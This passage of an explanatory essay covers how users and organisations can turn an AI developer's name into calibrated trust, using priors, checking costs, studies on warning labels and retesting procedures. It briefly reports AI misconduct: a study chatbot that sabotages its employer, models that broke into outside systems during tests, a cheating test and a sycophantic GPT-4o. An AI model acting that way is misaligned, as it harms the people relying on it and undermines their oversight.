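In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about all AI systems and all humans. One AI system's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general, but one person's misconduct no longer affected their opinion of humanity. The researchers suggest that people think AI systems are more alike than humans are.

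If customers react this way to real failures, a careful developer loses trust when a careless competitor's system misbehaves. Customers then judge the careful developer by the average, as buyers judge the good seller in Akerlof's market. Some of this loss is justified, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and in 2026 several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. Any further loss would mean that customers are giving the name too little weight.

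However, neither experiment by Manoli and colleagues measured trust in a system's accuracy, and a chatbot that sabotages its employer is very different from one that misreads an invoice. The stories also omitted the name of the chatbot's developer. If participants had known it, they might have blamed only that developer's products.

### Choosing quickly

Relying on a familiar name can be sensible even when the name is a weak cue, because a better judgement takes time. Ryan and colleagues describe this trade-off for programmers, whose rules of thumb are faster but less accurate than a careful examination of the code. Recognition alone can also be a highly valid cue when a person has heard of only one of the options.

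Relying on a familiar name makes sense when testing would save too little time to justify the effort. Suppose the bookkeeper processes 600 invoices a year and each error takes ten minutes to correct. If one assistant is 84% accurate and the other 82%, the better one would save her 12 errors, or two hours, a year. Suppose also that the familiar name identifies the better assistant 55% of the time. Because the assistants differ so little, testing each on 50 invoices would identify the better one only about 60% of the time. To be right 80% of the time, she would need to test each on about 500 invoices. She should pick the familiar name, because that much testing would save her only half an hour a year on average.

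The answer changes if the assistants might differ a lot in accuracy. If one is 90% accurate and the other 80%, the better assistant saves ten hours a year, and testing each on 50 invoices would identify it about 92% of the time. Choosing by the test instead of the name would save, on average, more than three and a half hours a year. The test is more valuable still if some errors, such as a false tax claim that nobody notices, do far more harm than ten minutes of lost work.

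A name can also help people decide where to spend their time. In *Trust Perceptions of Metadata in Open-Source Software* (2020), 38 professional programmers spent longer on code with a high reputation and clicked on more of the information about it. They may have treated reputation as a reason to look more closely, which is safer than relying on a weak cue to accept the code unread.

The defence applies better to choosing an assistant than to using it. The bookkeeper may save time by picking the familiar name, but she still has to decide each week how many entries to check.

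### Varying the name and the accuracy separately

To test whether people give a developer's name the right weight, an experiment would have to vary the name and the system's real accuracy independently. Participants could enter invoices with an assistant that is right either 90% or 60% of the time and carries either a famous developer's name or an unfamiliar one. The researchers would record how often participants accept its correct entries and how often they accept its wrong ones.

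Suppose people accept 90% of correct entries instead of 80% when they see the famous name, and 60% of wrong entries instead of 40%. The table shows the effect over 100 invoices, if accepting an error is as bad as making three unnecessary checks.

| Real accuracy | Extra correct entries accepted | Extra wrong entries accepted | Net effect of the famous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2 | Saves the equivalent of 3 checks |
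| 60% | 6 | 8 | Costs the equivalent of 18 checks |

The name has the same influence on people in both rows, but it helps them in one and harms them in the other. The experiments on interview feedback and computer code used only good outputs, so they could show only the benefit.

*Trust Perceptions of Metadata in Open-Source Software* came closer to this design by combining three levels of reputation with three levels of performance. But it varied the performance information shown on an imitation website, not whether the code worked. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction with Decision Support Systems* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) examined its three factors together, using computer aids that long predate today's AI assistants. The same combination of factors would suit a study of developers' names.

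Such a study should use the names of several real developers, because it needs to measure the opinions people already hold. It should also ask participants to estimate each assistant's accuracy before they see any output. The researchers could then compare those estimates with the measured accuracy of the developers' actual products on the same kind of invoice. Asking again after 20, 50 and 100 invoices would show how quickly experience corrects any mistake.

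## How can a user turn a name into calibrated trust?

The bookkeeper can run a small version of such an experiment on herself. Before she sees any output, she writes down how accurate she expects the assistant to be, then revises that estimate as results come in. Statisticians call the first estimate a prior. She can reasonably base it on the developer's name, but she also has to decide how much evidence should change her mind.

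### The name as a number of imaginary tests

One way to decide is to treat the name as a record of tests that she never ran. Suppose her prior is μ and she gives it the weight of *m* imaginary tests. If the assistant then gets *k* of *n* real cases right, her new estimate is

*(m × μ + k) / (m + n)*

A prior worth 100 tests hardly moves after ten real cases, while a prior worth two tests gives way almost at once.

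The right value of *m* depends on how much the developer's models differ from one another. Let μ be their average accuracy on tasks like hers and τ the standard deviation of their accuracies. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a success rate with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose variance is μ(1 − μ)/(*m* + 1) when it has the weight of *m* tests. That variance should equal τ², so

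*m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1*

With μ = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, *m* is 0.09/0.0025 − 1, or 35. With τ = 0.15, it is 3. If a developer's models all perform alike, it should take dozens of cases to overturn the prior. If they vary as widely as Google's did in Gray Swan's cheating test, a handful of real cases should outweigh the developer's name.

τ also has to include how much accuracy on the bookkeeper's own task varies from what public tests would predict. Suppose the developer's models differ by 5 points on a public test, and their accuracy on invoices typically differs by another 10 points from the accuracy predicted from that test. Variances from independent sources add, so τ is the square root of 5² + 10², or about 11 points, and *m* drops from 35 to about 6.

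People don't do this arithmetic well in their heads. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After every case, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's accuracy again. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as a calculation with imaginary tests would have moved them.

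They also carried impressions from one task to the next. People whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational. That seems too strict for real assistants, since models that do well at one task tend to do well at others. Still, the bookkeeper can guard against both habits by keeping a written tally for each task.

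### Discounting an old record

Suppose the developer's previous model read 90 of 100 invoices correctly in a published test. The developer has since replaced that model, so the bookkeeper counts each old result as a fifth of a new one, which turns 90 in 100 into 18 in 20. She then tries the current product on 30 of her own invoices, and it gets 21 right. Her new estimate is (18 + 21)/(20 + 30), or 78%. If she revised her original estimate of 90% only half as much as she should, like the participants in the experiment, she would end up at 84%.

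An assistant from a developer she has never heard of might start at 12 in 20. If it also gets 21 of 30 right, it ends at 33/50, or 66%, and the gap between the two assistants shrinks from 30 points to 12. If she knows less about the unknown developer, as she probably does, its prior should count as fewer than 20 imaginary tests, which shrinks the gap further.

The next table shows how much the starting point matters when the assistant gets 70% of her invoices right.

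| Starting estimate | Weight in imaginary tests | After 21 right in 30 | After 210 right in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, developer's models very alike (τ = 0.05) | 35 | 81% | 72% |
| 90%, old record counted at a fifth | 20 | 78% | 71% |
| 90%, developer's models very different (τ = 0.15) | 3 | 72% | 70% |
| 60%, unknown developer | 20 | 66% | 69% |

After 30 invoices, the estimates still differ by up to 15 points. After 300, the name hardly matters.

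*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a similar way to score models, also allows earlier evidence to be reused when there is good reason. Giving the old record a fifth of its weight is a judgement, but the bookkeeper can work out the assumption behind it. A fifth is about right if accuracy typically changes by 6 points from one version to the next. If the typical change were 2 points, the old record would deserve about 70% of its weight, and if it were 15 points, about 3%.

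A longer record would not help much. With typical changes of 6 points between models, even a million invoices processed by the old model would be only about as informative as 24 processed by the new one, because perfect knowledge of the old model leaves the size of the change unknown. A developer's long record can therefore justify less confidence in its newest model than the record's length suggests.

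### When to skip the check

The accuracy she needs depends on what an error costs. Suppose an error that slips through costs $100 more than one she catches, and checking an entry costs $5 of her time. If *p* is the assistant's accuracy, she should skip the check only if

*(1 − p) × $100 < $5*

So *p* must exceed 95%, and a good name alone is rarely enough for that. At the prior of 90%, she would lose an average of $10 for every $5 she saved by not checking.

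But a good name can greatly reduce the testing she needs. Her estimate passes 95% after 21 correct entries in a row if it starts at 18 in 20, but it would take 141 if it started at 12 in 20.

She could also do the work herself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this option in a cost model, along with checking an AI system's work and redoing what it got wrong. Suppose it costs the bookkeeper $7 to enter an invoice herself. If she checks everything the assistant does and her checks catch every error, each entry costs her $5 plus $7 times the chance that she has to redo it. That is $6.54 for the well-known developer's assistant, at 78% accuracy, and $7.38 for the unknown developer's, at 66%. Both assistants got 21 of 30 invoices right, but the costs are so close that the developer's name determines whether she should use the assistant, with checks, or enter the invoices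 herself.

An average can also hide which entries are safe to leave unchecked. Suppose an assistant is 90% accurate overall, but 98% accurate on the half of the entries it marks as certain and 82% on the rest. The bookkeeper can skip checking the certain half. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this reduction in checking on six kinds of document work from financial services, using four models. A reviewer had to check all of a tool's output when it stated no confidence, but only 49% when it had to cite its sources and state its confidence. Missed errors then stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. Having the tool review its own work reduced the share to 44%, but took about twice as long and kept missed errors within the limit in only 16 of 20 cases.

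If an error could be ruinous, no realistic personal test is enough. With a possible loss of $10,000 and the same $5 check, the required accuracy is 99.95%. Even an assistant that starts at 18 in 20 would need almost 4,000 correct entries in a row to reach that. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result, that the number of tests needed to verify whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy grows without limit as errors become rarer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) raises the idea of mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy. For the bookkeeper, one such action would be paying a supplier whose bank details have changed.

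### Does better information change what people do?

Someone can know how accurate an assistant is and still rely on it too much or too little. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, set up a laboratory market with 330 participants. Each judged 30 cases, deciding whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, a loan application deserved approval, or a hotel review was genuine. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones, by design, 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

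Some participants saw only the systems' names, which did not indicate quality. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the poor systems had high scores. The table gives the share of delegated decisions that went to a poor system.

| Poor systems among the ten | Names only | Names and accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% |

When six of the ten systems were poor, people did about as well as the scores allowed, since a third of the highly rated systems were poor. Participants who saw scores also earned more, except when nine of the ten systems were poor.

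The scores improved people's choice of system, but not their decisions about whether to use one. Another group of 30 had full information and knew for certain which system was good. They should have delegated every decision to it, but they delegated only 57.7% and earned about 20% less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

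The experiment supports giving people accuracy figures. But the systems changed after every case, so no name could acquire a reputation, and the experiment can't show whether people would use the figures well when they conflicted with a famous name's reputation.

Warnings, by contrast, are meant to make people rely on a system less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

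The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity. The largest effect was on moral trust, where a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would rate the chatbot lower than one who saw no label about 55% of the time. But the warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been right, or more willing to repair the conflict. A small effect on conviction, of up to a fifth of a standard deviation, remains possible.

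Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about factual mistakes, such as a wrong ledger entry, fail in the same way as warnings about advice on a quarrel. If they do, a bookkeeper who reads that her AI assistant "may make mistakes" could think less of it but check no more entries than before.

Labels on single answers have had small effects too. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that about 96% verified answers at least some of the time, most often by searching online. The researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. They varied whether the answer was correct and whether it came with a factuality indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources.

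On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The researchers had assigned these markers without regard to correctness, so the markers were as likely to mislead as to help. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, even though one incorrect answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the markers no longer affected their trust, but correctness had a very large effect.

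These were ratings of a single screenshot, so they don't show how people would act on the answers. But they suggest that a user should check whether answers are right rather than study the cues around them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this more directly. Their participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with assistants that argued for answers the researchers had chosen. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the advice of a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they came to accept the right assistant's advice 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48% of the time. A bookkeeper therefore can't tell whether an assistant is reliable by reading 100 plausible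 entries without comparing them with the correct ones.

### Users who cannot run a formal test

Most people have neither the time nor the expertise for formal tests, but they can use checks they already have to make as a test. The bookkeeper has to check the assistant's entries at first anyway, because the developer's name alone isn't enough to put the assistant above 95%. If she records the results, the first 30 checked entries become her test, with almost no extra work. She can also use last year's invoices if her accountant has already approved the entries.

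A test on just 20 invoices can rule out a bad assistant. An assistant that is right 60% of the time would get at least 18 right in fewer than 1% of such tests, while one that is right 90% of the time would do so in about two thirds. The test is too small to distinguish 90% from 95%, so she shouldn't switch products over a difference of one or two invoices.

Perfect scores are easy to overrate. With 20 right out of 20, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the assistant could never fail. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate, or a Bayesian interval that starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Both put the true accuracy after a perfect 20 between 84% and 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*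 (2026) also found that Wilson intervals work well with few cases. With 15 cases, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the bootstrap, a common resampling method.

If she may not know the right answers, for example when she asks about an unfamiliar tax rule, she should look for an independent test of the same version on the same task. Results for another version or task should count for less, and several reviews that repeat one test should count as one. Matching the task matters because people who have watched an AI system do one task often can't predict how it will do on another, as *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) notes.

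Asking the assistant or another model whether an answer is correct is no substitute for checking against known answers. *The Verification Tax* proves that any method of measuring calibration without known answers, including using a second model as judge, can be off by at least half the scale in the worst case.

A certificate could spare users some of this work. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who were shown prototype labels for AI models. Their trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, and they disagreed about whether developers should be able to certify their own models. The interviews show what makes a label persuasive, but a persuasive label may still be inaccurate, so a user should still ask who ran the test, and on which version and task.

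If she has neither known answers nor independent results, she has only the name to go on, and it may count for only a few imaginary tests. She can reasonably use the assistant where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and should ask a qualified person about the rest.

### A procedure for one person

1. Choose one task and estimate what a check costs and what an undetected error costs. Divide the first figure by the second. The assistant's work can go unchecked only if its error rate is below the result.
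2. Find out which model, version and settings the product uses, and look for independent results on a similar task. Turn them into a prior, such as 18 in 20 for a strong record with the previous version, or 4 in 5 for a good name without relevant results.
3. Run 20 to 30 cases with known answers through the product itself. Include awkward ones, such as faded receipts, about as often as they occur in ordinary work.
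4. Add the real results to the imaginary ones and compare the estimate with the required accuracy. If it falls short, check every answer or do the task without the assistant.
5. After checking stops, continue to check one answer in ten at random, as well as any answer that could do serious harm.

The user should retest when the developer announces a new version, when the answers change noticeably in length or style, or when the work changes, for example because a foreign supplier sends invoices in another currency. Three or more errors in 20 random checks also justify a new test, because an assistant that is 97% accurate would make that many by chance only about 2% of the time. Retesting every three months is also sensible, since some updates are unannounced. After a version change, the user should count an old tally of 39 in 50 as only about 8 in 10 and add the new results to it.

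### A procedure for an organisation

An organisation makes the same decision thousands of times, so it can justify a much larger test. A firm that processes 50,000 invoices a year and checks each one for $5 spends $250,000 on checking. Testing 500 invoices would cost about $2,500, which the firm would recover if the results allowed it to skip 1% of its checks that year.

One successful demonstration is not enough to show that a system is reliable. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, and 57 produced a completely correct result in one run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that required at least 99% accuracy, the same output on repeated runs, genuine citations, and stated confidence that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. One model averaged 93% across all tasks but only 32% at reconciling account balances. The standard reflects one practitioner's view.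 Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so real documents might produce more failures.

An organisation could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the deployer to name the model, version and host, and to agree in the contract to announce changes. Use a dated version where possible.
2. Collect several hundred real cases for each task, and have two people work out the correct answers separately. An error in Ahuja's answer key at first made two models look wrong when they were right.
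3. Run every case three times with the instructions and settings that staff will use. Check that cited passages exist, and record the results for each task separately.
4. Use half of the cases to choose the level of stated confidence below which staff must review an answer. Use the other half to confirm that few errors get past that rule.
5. Build the rule into the software, so that it holds risky payments until a person approves them. A warning in the staff manual might change opinions without changing what people do.
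6. Before using a second assistant as a checker, measure how often both fail on the same cases.

The organisation should also decide in advance which events will trigger a retest and how much of the test to repeat.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | The full test, with old results counted at about a fifth |
| New instructions, settings or host | The same cases as before, to isolate the effect of the change |
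| New type of document or language | A test on fresh cases of that kind |
| More corrections by staff, or a reported incident elsewhere | Cases that resemble the failure, then the full test if the problem appears |
| New powers, such as making payments | Tests for harmful actions, and the calculation of required accuracy |
| Three months without any of these | The same cases as before, plus some new ones |

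A user needs to redo the calculation when the assistant gains new powers, even if its accuracy stays the same. If it moves from drafting entries to making payments, and the cost of an undetected error rises from $100 to $2,000, the accuracy required to let it work unchecked rises from 95% to 99.75%.
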